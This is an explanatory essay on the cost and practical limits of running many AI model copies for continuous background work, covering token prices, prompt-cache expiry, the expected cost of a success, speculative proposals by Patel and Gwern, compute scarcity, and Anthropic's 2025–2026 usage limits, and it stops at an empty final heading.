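# Economic and practical limits on running many copies of capable AI for continuous background tasks

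## What it takes to keep a copy of an AI model working all day

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Most people use these models by typing a request and waiting for the answer, but the models can also work when nobody is waiting. A firm can have one read its server logs through the night or revise a sales forecast every morning, and it can start a thousand copies as easily as one. Whether that would be worth paying for depends first on what a single copy costs to run for a day.

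A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer fixes during training and stores as files. Training a leading model costs a great deal of money, but copying the files afterwards costs almost nothing. Running the model takes computing power, which engineers call inference compute to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. For every piece of text the model produces, chips must hold the weights in memory and do a new round of arithmetic, and they aren't free for other work in the meantime. A copy of a model is one running instance of it. Many copies can share the same weights, and one group of chips can serve many copies at once, which lowers the cost of each, but every copy uses some share of the chips while it is reading or writing.

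A background task is work that a copy does without a person waiting for the result. The simplest kind is watching, as when a copy reads a family's bank transactions every half hour and flags any charge that nobody in the family made. Another kind is modelling, which means keeping a description or forecast up to date as facts arrive. For example, a copy might revise a bakery's estimate of tomorrow's bread sales whenever the weather report or order book changes. The third kind is preparing or searching in advance, such as drafting answers overnight to the letters a landlord will open in the morning, or looking for cheaper routes for a holiday that a family has not yet booked. The bank watcher reads a lot and writes almost nothing, while the letter drafter writes a good deal. Developers charge more for writing than for reading, so two copies that are on for the same number of hours can cost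 very different amounts.

### What happens between calls

A language model runs only when a program calls it. In each call, the program sends the model some text, the model computes a reply, and the computation ends. A copy assigned to keep watch all day does no computation between calls. The model also retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program sends the full context again each time, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains of the company's coding agent. The context is everything the model must read in a call. For an agent, this includes its instructions, the background to the project, every earlier message and result, and whatever is new.

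"Continuous" work therefore takes one of two forms. A program can call the model repeatedly on a schedule, which is how assistants such as the open-source OpenClaw run at intervals. Or it can give the model one long job in which each step leads to the next. The long job is also a chain of calls. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a maximum of 128,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) for a single reply. At 50 tokens a second, a model reaches that limit in about 43 minutes, and the program around it must then make a new call.

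Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports a demonstration in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. The account is Anthropic's own, and a demonstration is not ordinary use. Still, it establishes that many copies can already run together for days, which leaves open how much it costs to run them.

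An agent's idle time between calls can cost nothing. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of $0.08 per hour of session running time for its hosted agent service, on top of the cost of tokens. The charge accrues only while the agent is running, not while it waits for its next message.

### Tokens, prices and the cost of a day

Developers charge for their models by the token. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. OpenAI's rate card lists separate charges for input (what the model reads), cached input (repeated text, at a discount) and output (what the model writes), which are added together to price a piece of work. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for long-running coding and office work, has a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Across the current Claude range, output tokens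 cost five times as much as input tokens.

Leaving the discount aside for a moment, the cost of keeping a copy at work follows from a short formula:

daily cost = calls per day × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A copy of Opus 5.5 that reads a 50,000-token context and writes a 500-token reply at every check costs 21 cents per check, 20 for the reading and 1 for the reply. Checking every 30 minutes (48 times a day) costs about $10 a day, and checking every minute (1,440 times a day) costs about $302. A copy that writes continuously at 50 tokens a second produces 4.32 million tokens a day, which cost about $86 before any charge for what it reads.

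About 95 per cent of the watcher's cost comes from rereading the same 50,000 tokens, so its designer has more control over the cost than whoever sets the prices. If the operator can cut the context to 5,000 tokens, the cost of checking every half hour falls to $1.44 a day, and the cost of checking every minute falls to about $43 a day.

Few copies of an AI model that work all day would spend the whole day writing. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, which costs 58 cents including running time, or about $14 for 24 such hours. At 50 tokens a second, writing 15,000 tokens takes five minutes. The model would spend the rest of the hour reading and waiting for other programs to finish. Assuming that a copy writes nonstop gives an upper limit on its output at that speed, and this may be close to the actual output in a long search for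 ideas, where output matters most. At the same speed, a thousand copies of Fable 5.2, whose output costs $40 per million tokens, would cost about $173,000 a day if they all wrote without pause.

The choice of model affects the cost more than anything else. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic offers for sorting and routing text, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts up to 100,000 tokens. With it, the same half-hourly watcher costs 25 cents a day, and the one that runs every minute costs $7.56. OpenAI charges developers $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so the same two schedules cost about $25 and $756 a day. This hundredfold difference is a fair comparison only if the small model catches what the large one would.

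Some assumptions in the example keep the price low. A reply of 500 tokens is short for a model that reasons at length before it answers. If each check took 5,000 tokens of output, its price would rise from 21 to 30 cents. The example also holds the context steady at 50,000 tokens, but contexts tend to grow. In the simplest case, described in *The Hidden Economics of AI Agents* (Renji, 2026), a first turn with 100 tokens in and 100 out leaves 200 tokens of history, which the second turn has to send again along with its own 100. When every call adds a fixed amount to the history, the total input over a run grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

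Suppose a watcher runs a check every half hour and keeps everything it reads and writes. Each check adds 3,000 tokens, made up of one web page and a 500-token reply. The first day costs about $24, compared with less than $11 if the program discarded each page after use. Checks every minute would fill Opus 5.5's maximum context of a million tokens in a little over five hours. To limit this growth, operators have the model periodically replace its history with a summary. This saves money, but the summary may leave out a detail that later matters.

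### When the cache expires between checks

Developers offer prompt caching so that operators don't have to pay full price for a model to read the same text 1,440 times a day. When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results that it needs to refer back to earlier tokens. Prompt caching stores those results so that later calls can skip the computation. According to OpenAI's guide, the cache holds these results and not the text itself. The operator pays somewhat more than the normal input price when a text first goes into the cache, and a small fraction of the normal price each time a later call uses the stored version.

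A model can reuse cached text only if the new text matches it exactly from the first token onwards, so changing one word near the top forces the model to process everything after it again. A monitoring program might naturally open each call with the date and time, which would lose the whole saving. OpenAI advises developers to put timestamps and other changing content at the end. Caching works well for monitoring because the instructions stay the same and only the latest reading is new. It is less suited to modelling, because when a forecast relies on a description that the copy keeps rewriting, each revision invalidates the cache from that point on.

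The cache also expires. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, gives a standard lifetime of five minutes, which resets with each use at no extra charge. Writing to this cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, while writing to a cache that lasts an hour costs twice the input price. Reading from either costs a twentieth of the input price on Opus 5.5 and a tenth on most older Claude models. Whether caching saves money therefore depends on how often the copy checks what it is watching. The table gives the daily cost of running the example's watcher on Opus 5.5 if its 50,000 tokens of context stay unchanged all day.

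| Interval between checks | No cache | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $302.40 | $29.04 | $29.19 |
| 4 minutes | $75.60 | $7.44 | $7.59 |
| 6 minutes | $50.40 | $62.40 | $5.19 |
| 30 minutes | $10.08 | $12.48 | $1.35 |
| 2 hours | $2.52 | $3.12 | $4.92 |

In the table's column for the five-minute cache, the daily cost jumps once checks are more than five minutes apart. A copy that checks every four minutes always finds the cache warm and costs about $7 a day. A copy that checks every six minutes never does, so it pays the higher write price each time and costs $62 a day, despite checking less often. A developer's note, *Anthropic prompt cache has a 5-minute TTL by default* (2026), calls a five-minute wait the worst of both choices for this reason and recommends either staying under the limit or waiting at least 20 minutes. With the one-hour cache, the jump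 comes at a longer interval, and checking every half hour costs $1.35 a day, less than checking every two hours at any of the prices in the table.

Under Anthropic's pricing, infrequent checks therefore cost little in total but a lot per check. An operator who has a Claude model check something a few times a day pays full price every time, because both of Anthropic's caches expire before the next check. This depends partly on what each developer chooses to sell. OpenAI's cache lasts at least 30 minutes on its newer models, and operators can buy a minimum of 12 hours by paying 2.5 times the input price for the write. Twelve checks spread over a day would then need two writes and ten cheap reads, and the input would cost about half as much as it would without a cache.

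The table assumes that nothing in the context changes, which is when caching saves the most. In practice, a copy that monitors something has to read new information. If the copy that looks every minute also reads a new web page each time, at the full input price, and then discards it, it costs about $43 a day instead of $29. That is still a seventh of the price without a cache. Both developers also halve their prices for work they can process whenever it suits them. This discount is useful for tasks that can usually wait, such as drafting tomorrow's letters, but not for watching a bank account.

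### What a useful result costs

These figures are all prices per attempt, and attempts can fail. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), a preprint on how companies manage several AI suppliers, recommends a measure from Erol and colleagues, the expected cost of a successful result, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs 20 cents and works half the time, each success costs 40 cents on average.

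Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate can reverse a ranking of models by price. In Costa's worked example, three models try to resolve help-desk requests. The most expensive costs 24 cents per attempt and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which works out to 32 cents per resolved request. The cheapest costs 4.4 cents per attempt but succeeds only 12 per cent of the time, so each resolved request costs about 37 cents. Costa chose the success rates for illustration, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. In measurements he cites from GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, the more accurate of two models from 2025 was also the more expensive per solved task. It solved 62 per cent of the tasks at $3.54 per solved task, while its rival solved 53 per cent at 98 cents. Since neither the best nor the cheapest model is always the better buy, an operator has to measure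 the success rate on the task at hand.

The formula assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure. When nobody is waiting for the result of background work, perhaps nobody checks it closely either, and a task won't be retried if its wrong answer goes unnoticed.

The same division can give discouraging results for watching, because most checks find nothing and the operator pays for all of them. Suppose the family's bank account shows one wrongful charge a month. At $10 a day, the half-hourly watcher costs about $300 for each charge it can find, or about $400 if it misses one in four. With the one-hour cache, these figures drop to about $40 and $54, as long as the new transactions add little text. With Haiku 5.5, even without a cache, they are about $8 and $10, if the small model misses no more than the large one. Depending on the set-up, the service is either far too expensive or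 a fair purchase for someone who stands to lose $50 a month.

The copies look much better when compared with human labour. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people before holidays and illness, and about five in practice. Assuming each hour of work costs the employer $30, the post costs $720 a day. The same money buys more than 3,400 uncached checks by Opus 5.5, or one every 25 seconds. The copy reads the equivalent of a short novel at each check, far more than a person could read in that time.

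The comparison with a guard's wage favors the copy in one respect, because a guard also walks over to the door and deals with what is there. It also has limited relevance, because firms staff very few posts around the clock and nobody has ever been paid to do most of the tasks in question. No family employs a clerk to read its bank statement every half hour. A copy would replace checking the statement once a month or not at all, which costs nothing. At a price far below a wage, copies could take over existing night shifts where they do the job well enough. But new monitoring would have to be worth its own price, so the savings on wages are no reason to expect a vast amount of it.

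Expectations about that new watching differ widely. Some people think copies are already so cheap that they will eventually watch and model almost everything of value and prepare for most of what people might ask. Others expect computing power to stay scarce, so that whoever controls the chips will use them for more urgent work that someone is waiting for and will pay more for. A third group expects the watching to happen, but with ordinary software and small models doing most of it and calling a capable model only when something turns up. Which view is right depends on how much each extra check or copy adds to what earlier ones have found, whether demand grows enough as prices fall to put copies to work almost everywhere, how many copies the available hardware can run, and who checks what they produce.

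## The view that cheap copies will watch and model almost everything

In most large companies, far more happens than managers can follow. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company without that limit, where every job is held by future AI models that can do almost anything a person can. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, developed the essay in 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who work on the economics of AI. He presented it as casual speculation and was 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such companies would work.

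### A company run by copies of one manager

Patel uses Google as an example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knows the work of some 200,000 employees mainly through reports and meetings. A model with Pichai's judgment could look at all of that work directly, because Google could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed. Patel imagines these copies replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. They would set the strategy for every product, review every proposed change to the company's software, answer every customer's message and handle all negotiations. Since every copy would have the same goals for the company, Patel expects the company to act more like a single mind than any human firm can.

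Not all of this is background work, because a customer who has written in is waiting for a reply. Patel describes the monitoring more plainly in a podcast conversation with Erdil and Besiroglu, where he restates the idea with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the manager. In this version, copies are "monitoring the whole organization" to keep it to one plan, and then merge back into a central model.

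In the Google version, this central model learns from everything the copies see. Patel suggests that the copies could write summaries or pass on their internal representations directly, or that engineers could edit the central model's weights to add a particular lesson. Written summaries would work with today's models, but editing the weights would require a model that keeps changing while the company uses it. If the central model could combine what the copies learned, even a check that found nothing urgent would add to what the company knows, so far more watching would be worth its cost.

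Running the central model is the most expensive job in the company. Patel thinks it would be worth $100 billion a year to Google, because more valuable decisions justify more computing power. He imagines the model evaluating a purchase of eBay. It simulates the regulators' response and three years of market activity, then uses its last five minutes of data centre time to evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies.

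His collaborators are less sure that so much should be run centrally. When Patel asked them whether central planning would be best after such advances, Erdil guessed that it probably wouldn't be. Besiroglu saw some reasons for it, since sensors everywhere could collect information and a much larger model could interpret it in one place, but he added that a bigger economy is also harder to plan. Patel suggested that Apple, with its present computers, might be able to manage ancient Uruk's economy but not today's world economy. Modelling almost everything would face the same difficulty, because every company's copies would become part of what its rivals and suppliers had to model.

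### Searching for ideas nobody asked for

Patel had also asked why language models, which have read more than any scientist, had apparently never made a major discovery. The independent writer Gwern Branwen took up this puzzle in 2025. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points out that people go on thinking when they have nothing in particular to do, and that now and then an idea comes to them about something they had not considered for years. A language model does no such thinking between calls, and it learns nothing from them. Gwern suspects that the brain is forever trying out combinations of things it knows, and he proposes a way for a model to do the same:

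1. A program picks two pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. Gwern's draft instructions have it consider, for example, whether the two pose the same problem in different fields, or whether they contradict each other in a revealing way.
3. A second model acts as a critic and scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
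4. The program adds the ideas that score well to the store, where later rounds can draw on them.

The design relies on criticism being easier than invention, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. Gwern thinks combining two items at a time is enough, because a later round can combine a good stored pair with a third item. He worries that the search may find ideas that merely fool the critic, and asks whether something more reliable should review ideas before the program saves them.

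Nearly all pairs produce nothing useful. A store of *n* texts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 texts. If Opus 5.5 reads 3,500 tokens and writes 1,200 in each round, counting the work of both the inventor and the critic, a round would cost 3.8 cents and one pass through all the pairs would cost $1.9 million. Each idea added to the store then creates another 10,000 pairs. This growth encourages Gwern, who cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which combining old ideas can yield a steady stream of new ones even though people take the easy ones first. But it also makes the search hard to shorten, because a dull pair may become interesting as the store changes. The most valuable connections may also lie between the subjects that seem least related.

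Gwern calls the cost of all these fruitless rounds the "daydreaming tax". From the human example, he guesses that background thinking might take up to 20 times as much computation as the task itself. He also says that a good solution could cost 100 times as much per task, and he doesn't reconcile the two guesses. For the hour-long coding session that costs 58 cents at Anthropic's prices, a ratio of 20 would add about $11.60, while a hundredfold cost would come to $58. He expects savings from cheap electricity or batch processing to be modest by comparison. The half-price rate that developers offer for work that can wait would only reduce a twentyfold tax to tenfold.

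He thinks few users would pay this much for an occasional insight. He expects the buyers to be researchers, heavy users, autonomous agents and AI developers, and the developers might spend billions of dollars on the search. A developer could pay for it once, train small models on the ideas that survive and sell those models cheaply to everyone. The search would also protect the developer from imitators, because a rival can train on another model's answers only for questions it thinks to ask. This is a good reason to expect a lot of background search at a few companies, but not to expect most firms and households to run their own.

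### A personal model that is never idle

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes something closer to constant watching for ordinary people. Everyone would have a model trained on their own emails, notes and decisions until it shares their tastes and values. The model would screen every incoming message for fraud and manipulation, which he expects to become too skilful for people to spot unaided. His great-aunt already has her daughter screen her phone calls because she no longer trusts herself to recognise a scam. The model would also direct other agents for its owner, and when idle it could run the daydreaming loop or work out better questions to ask its owner.

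Gwern treats any pause in this work as a fault: "If it's sitting idle, then something has gone wrong." This makes more sense if each owner has a reserved chip, as Gwern suggests for the first customers, than at metered prices, because a reserved chip costs much the same whether it is busy or not, while an idle copy on metered pricing costs nothing. But a separately trained model can't save money by sharing weights and chips with other users. Gwern estimates that continually retraining a model as it works costs more than three times as much as normal use, although he thinks a personal model could make up some of this by being smaller.

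Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, sell it first to people such as chief executives and researchers, and release cheaper versions later. At $1,000 a month, a million subscribers would pay $12 billion a year. Covering all of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would cost more than $3 trillion a year, so the proposal can't reach most people until the price falls far below that level. He rates his confidence in the proposal as "possible".

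### What has to be true

Patel and Gwern draw on several independent claims. One is that a firm can spread the cost of training over many copies. If it costs $10 million to teach a model everything about a company's data centres, that comes to $1,000 per copy for 10,000 copies. This is a good reason to train the copies better than anyone would train a single employee, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running them.

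Copies also need no recruiting and never get tired, and a firm can run a thousand of them for a single afternoon. Patel writes that once a company has one first-rate AI engineer, an extra copy "costs pennies". That may be true of starting the copy, but an Opus 5.5 that writes continuously costs about $86 a day to run.

Erdil also stresses in the podcast that AI copies can share knowledge. Every person has to learn from scratch, but once an AI learns something, every copy will know it. He adds that a company with twice as many chips gets more than twice the work, because it can train a better model as well as run more copies. Shared knowledge helps more with watching when the copies watch similar things. Ten thousand copies reading the logs of similar servers could teach one another a good deal, but a copy that watches a family's bank account has little to learn from one that revises a bakery's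 forecasts.

Most of the case for constant checking rests on a further claim, that rare findings are valuable enough to pay for all the checks that find nothing. This holds when:

chance that a check finds something × value of the finding > cost of the check

The watcher from the earlier example costs 21 cents per check without a cache. To break even by finding wrongful charges of $50, it has to find one at least every 238 checks on average. If it is looking for a business insight worth $1 billion, one find in 4.8 billion checks is enough. At one check every half hour, a firm would break even if it found such an insight once every 270,000 years on average.

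With stakes that high, almost any amount of checking can be justified on paper, which makes the argument attractive but hard to trust. Nobody knows from experience whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and whether the checks are worth making depends on which it is. Neither Patel nor Gwern offers a measurement. The daydreaming loop would be easier to test, because a research group could run it for a week and count the good ideas. If one pair in 10,000 produced a good idea, each good idea would cost $380, plus someone's time to sort it from the bad ideas that got past the critic.

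The value and the chance on the left of the formula are also easy to overstate. The value should be what the family gains over what would have happened anyway. If the bank refunds wrongful charges that customers find on their monthly statements, catching one within half an hour is worth much less than $50. The chance should be that the next check finds something the earlier ones missed, which usually falls as the number of checks grows.

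### What $100 billion a year would buy

Patel's $100 billion a year is $274 million a day, which buys about 14 trillion output tokens at $20 per million. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough calculation from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in total. Google's central model would produce about 70 per cent as much as OpenAI's models then produced for all their users. The industry has grown since. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's traffic from developers' programs is nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, which may include input as well as output.

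At 50 tokens a second, 14 trillion tokens would keep about 3.2 million copies writing all day. If Google spent the same money on watching, it could pay for 27 million copies that each read 50,000 tokens every half hour, or about 200 million with the one-hour cache. Even 27 million is more than 130 copies for each of Google's 200,000 employees, which comes close to watching everything inside a single company. Google might be able to run even more, because it designs its own AI chips and would not have to pay another developer's list price.

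The central model would still take up to a quarter of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. That revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, according to ITPro's *‘The fastest adoption of any model in our history’*. Alphabet already invests on this scale, with $195 billion to $205 billion planned for 2026, about twice Patel's figure, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*. But that investment also has to serve Google's search users and cloud customers.

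One reader of Patel's essay objected that it "basically assumes infinite revenue". Another estimated that all the AI data centres in the United States could supply a workforce in the low to middle tens of millions, so firms would have to ration copies even after the models became good enough. The same reader questioned the value of dividing a job among many copies. A fixed budget buys the same number of tokens whether one copy writes them or ten do. Ten copies finish sooner but use some of the tokens to keep one another informed, so a firm that is short of money but not time should use one. This argument is persuasive for a single large project but less so for watching, where ten copies can look at ten different things without consulting one another. A reader who disagreed expected coordination to add almost no overhead and the number of AIs to reach billions eventually.

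Patel argues that the stakes justify the cost, because a single strategic insight could be worth billions of dollars to Google and an overlooked risk could cost it tens of billions. However, he is certain only that Google should spend a much smaller amount, more than $1 billion a year, on the central model. Spending $1 billion would take about 0.25% of Google's 2025 revenue and keep about 32,000 copies writing all day. One good decision could repay it. To justify spending $100 billion, Google would need about fifty insights a year worth $2 billion each that the $1 billion version had missed.

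OpenAI's current use of AI shows how much a company will spend when the work is valuable. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that the company's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest users of its coding agent, Codex, within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to at least two and a half copies working around the clock. Spread over Google's 200,000 employees, $100 billion a year would be about $1,370 per person per day, more than twice what an OpenAI researcher usually uses but far less than the heaviest spenders use.

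These figures make Patel's sum seem less far-fetched, but they come from people who gave the copies a task and wanted the result, so they offer little evidence of what a company would pay for work that nobody requested. High stakes may even make routine monitoring less likely, because a company that believes an extra hour of computing could improve a decision worth billions has a strong reason to use its chips for that first and check the server logs later.

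## The view that scarce compute will go to more urgent work

A chip that spends an hour reading server logs can't spend the same hour answering customers. The opportunity cost of that hour is the value of the best alternative use. While chips are scarce, a background task is worth running only if it is worth more per hour of chip time than that alternative, even if it costs less than paying a person to do it.

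Suppose a company has 100 chip-hours a day, cannot get more, and could use them for the following jobs.

| Job | Chip-hours it could use each day | Value per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 50 | $30 |
| Writing software its engineers have asked for | 40 | $20 |
| Watching payments for fraud | 20 | $12 |
| Reading server logs | 60 | $6 |
| Searching for new product ideas | no limit | $1 |

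The values of the last three jobs are averages over many checks that find nothing. If a copy can check the logs three times per chip-hour, and one check in 1,000 finds a fault worth $2,000, each check is worth $2 and each chip-hour $6. A person might need an hour for every check, so at $30 an hour the copy does work that would cost $90 in human labour per chip-hour. The company should still leave the logs unread, because customers and software take the first 90 chip-hours and fraud watching takes the other 10. Checking the logs would have to be worth more than $12 per chip-hour to displace any of that work.

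With 200 chip-hours, the company could do all of the first four jobs and spend the last 30 looking for ideas. But if it stays at 100 and discovers a new use worth $25 per chip-hour that can absorb 60 of them, customers and the new use will use all 100, so all the background work will stop and the engineers will have to wait.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the company cannot get more chips. If it could rent them for $2 an hour, it would rent enough to read the logs and would drop only the search for ideas. For an ordinary buyer, the price already reflects what others would pay for the chips, so anyone willing to spend $302 a day on the minute-by-minute watcher described earlier can have it. Scarcity can still crowd out background work if it raises that price, or if a developer rations a service instead of charging more for it. A developer may also keep chips for its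 own research instead of renting them out.

### Doctors, engineers and AI researchers

In a 2024 Noahpinion essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith uses opportunity cost to explain how people could keep jobs that AI does better. He imagines an hour-long medical appointment in which an AI would produce $1,000 of value and a human doctor would produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment loses $1,000. The human doctor therefore keeps the appointment, although the AI is five times better at it. Econlib makes a similar point about radiologists, who can take on work that needs judgment while the computing power goes to diagnosing thousands of other scans.

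Background tasks usually have no human professional to take them over when compute is needed elsewhere. A family that had AI monitoring its bank account, for example, would go back to reading its statement once a month. Such monitoring is easier to give up than a medical appointment because nobody was expecting it.

Adding chips can lower the opportunity cost of AI, because a new task has to beat only the least valuable use that still gets chips. In the example, doubling the supply lowers the value of that use from $12 to $1. The value stays high only if people keep finding valuable new uses as fast as manufacturers add chips, and the theory of comparative advantage cannot settle whether they will. Smith therefore goes too far when he answers technologists, who often tell him that compute will become too cheap for any of this to matter, by saying that the opportunity cost of AI rises "without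 limit". He reasons that more AI makes society richer and that a richer society wants more of what AI does best. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Am I Stronger Yet?'s reply to Smith, objects more broadly that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that do not hold with very capable AI.

Smith also fears that AI could take energy and land that people need, and he now reads his essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres. Such a limit would deliberately keep compute scarce. The least valuable copies would be cut first, many of them background copies.

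Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* applies a version of this argument to AI companies themselves. Many people in the industry expect a developer to run millions of copies of an AI once it is as good as the company's best researchers. The article argues that this would take chips away from experiments, and that a shortage of chips for experiments is already what holds research back. It cites a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. It concludes that "it makes sense to run zero copies" unless they have better ideas than the best human researchers, so a model whose ideas were 90 per cent as good would get no chips.

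The magazine's own cost estimates suggest that at least some copies would be worth running. It estimates that owning 100,000 chips costs about $1.6 billion a year, or $1.83 per chip-hour. A one-day experiment on 1,000 chips therefore costs about $44,000, while a copy of Opus 5.5 that writes all day costs $86 at list price. The copy would pay for itself if it made the experiment just 0.2 per cent more valuable, perhaps by catching a mistake in the set-up. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, so they evidently find some copies worth running. The objection is stronger against the millions of copies that the magazine had in mind. A million copies writing nonstop would cost $31 billion a year at the same price, and the last of them would have little left to improve.

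In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Even so, he thinks the leading developers use only about 40 per cent of their capacity to serve customers and that this share is falling. The rest goes to research and training new models.

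These are an outsider's estimates, but if they are roughly right, developers value an extra megawatt of research at more than the tens of millions of dollars they could earn by renting it out. A background task inside such a company has to be worth more than research that its leaders already rank above paying customers. Outside customers can get compute for background tasks more easily, because a developer that sells tokens at a posted price doesn't ask whether anyone is waiting for the answer, but they risk having to pay more. Dylan Patel says that SpaceX has sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, and he expects prices to rise further if the two largest developers try to buy most of the world's new chips.

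### The subscribers who never switched it off

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on subscribers' use of its coding agent, Claude Code, to start a month later. Monthly subscriptions cost up to $200, and subscribers paid nothing extra for each token. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), the company said that some of the tool's keenest users were running it "continuously in the background, 24/7". One user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of service on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

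In an email to subscribers reported by VentureBeat, the company said that such use was "impacting system capacity for all". It told most subscribers on the top plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, its cheaper model at the time, or 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4, its best and more expensive one. The Sonnet 4 allowance was enough to keep about 1.4 to 2.9 copies running all week, but not a whole fleet. The Opus 4 allowance could keep one copy running for only about a seventh to a quarter of the week.

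Anthropic also blamed people who shared or resold their accounts, so not all of the heaviest use came from individuals running copies in the background. Claude Code mostly does programming that users assign to it, so the episode is better evidence about long jobs than about watching or searching that nobody requested.

A flat price works when customers can use a service only as much as their own time allows. At 58 cents an hour, the rate in Anthropic's coding example, a programmer who uses Opus 5.5 for two hours on each of 20 working days consumes about $23 worth of service a month. One copy that works around the clock for 30 days consumes $418 worth, and ten copies consume $4,180 worth. The subscriber pays the same in every case, so they have reason to start another copy for any task with some value, and no reason to consider what else the compute could be used for.

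Other subscribers end up paying for the heaviest users. If a typical subscriber on the $200 plan used $100 worth of service, it would take about 200 of them to make up for one who used $20,000 worth. List prices probably overstate what Anthropic lost, because they include its profit. But the heavy user's copies still occupied the chips, and other subscribers got slower or less reliable service. Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* reports that subscribers who reached the new limits could buy more usage at the standard price for developers, so continuous use remained available to anyone who would pay for it by the token.

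### Where the limits stand in late 2026

Anthropic tightened its rules on automated use the following spring. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw and similar third-party tools from 5 April 2026. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, again cited capacity and said that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products.

Cost estimates for these assistants vary widely. The Next Web (2026) put a full day of one OpenClaw assistant at $1,000 to $5,000 at developers' prices. Even the low end of that range is hard to reach with a single copy. At the $5 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7 that spring, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens of reading, or one call with a 100,000-token context every 43 seconds all day, without caching. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst at the research firm who called himself a demanding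 user reported $25 to $50 a day for his own assistant, which did coding, document review and other tasks. The lower range looks more typical, although it comes from only one person, and it still adds up to $750 to $1,500 a month.

The analyst had relied on the assistant every day while his subscription covered it, but he didn't think it was worth the full price. If other subscribers felt the same way, the round-the-clock use of 2025 is weak evidence of how many copies people would run at their own expense.

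In May 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that all automated use would move to a separate monthly credit from 15 June. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that the credit would range from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, and that Anthropic would charge use against it at full developer prices. *Claude Credit Overhaul* (2026), by Digital Applied, a consultancy that advises companies on AI costs, cites an estimate by the software company Zed that subscriptions had been giving automated users service worth 15 to 30 times what they paid. For a $20 plan, that would be $300 to $600 a month.

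On the day of the announcement, OpenAI responded by offering new business customers two free months of its coding agent. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. Automated use continued to count toward the same limits as other use, and the company promised notice before trying again. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, a help page Anthropic has since published, describes credit that some subscriptions now include for use at developers' prices.

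Meanwhile, Anthropic was raising its general limits. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave subscribers 50 per cent more use of Claude Code each week from 13 May to 19 August. Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a smaller increase of 25 per cent became permanent on 14 September.

The best models stayed scarcer. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* describes a July rule that let subscribers to the more expensive plans use only half of their usage allowance on Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest widely available model. Subscribers to the $20 plan got a single $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. Anthropic admitted that demand for the model had been hard to manage. It had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions altogether, and The Decoder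 suspects it relented because OpenAI had released a similar model at a third of the cost.

As the scarcity view predicts, Anthropic has rationed its strongest model and third-party automated tools most strictly, while giving ordinary subscribers more. But its main aim seems to have been to stop light users from paying for heavy ones. It has never refused to sell continuous use at full price, and it has twice retreated from tighter rules while facing competition from OpenAI.

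### Research overnight

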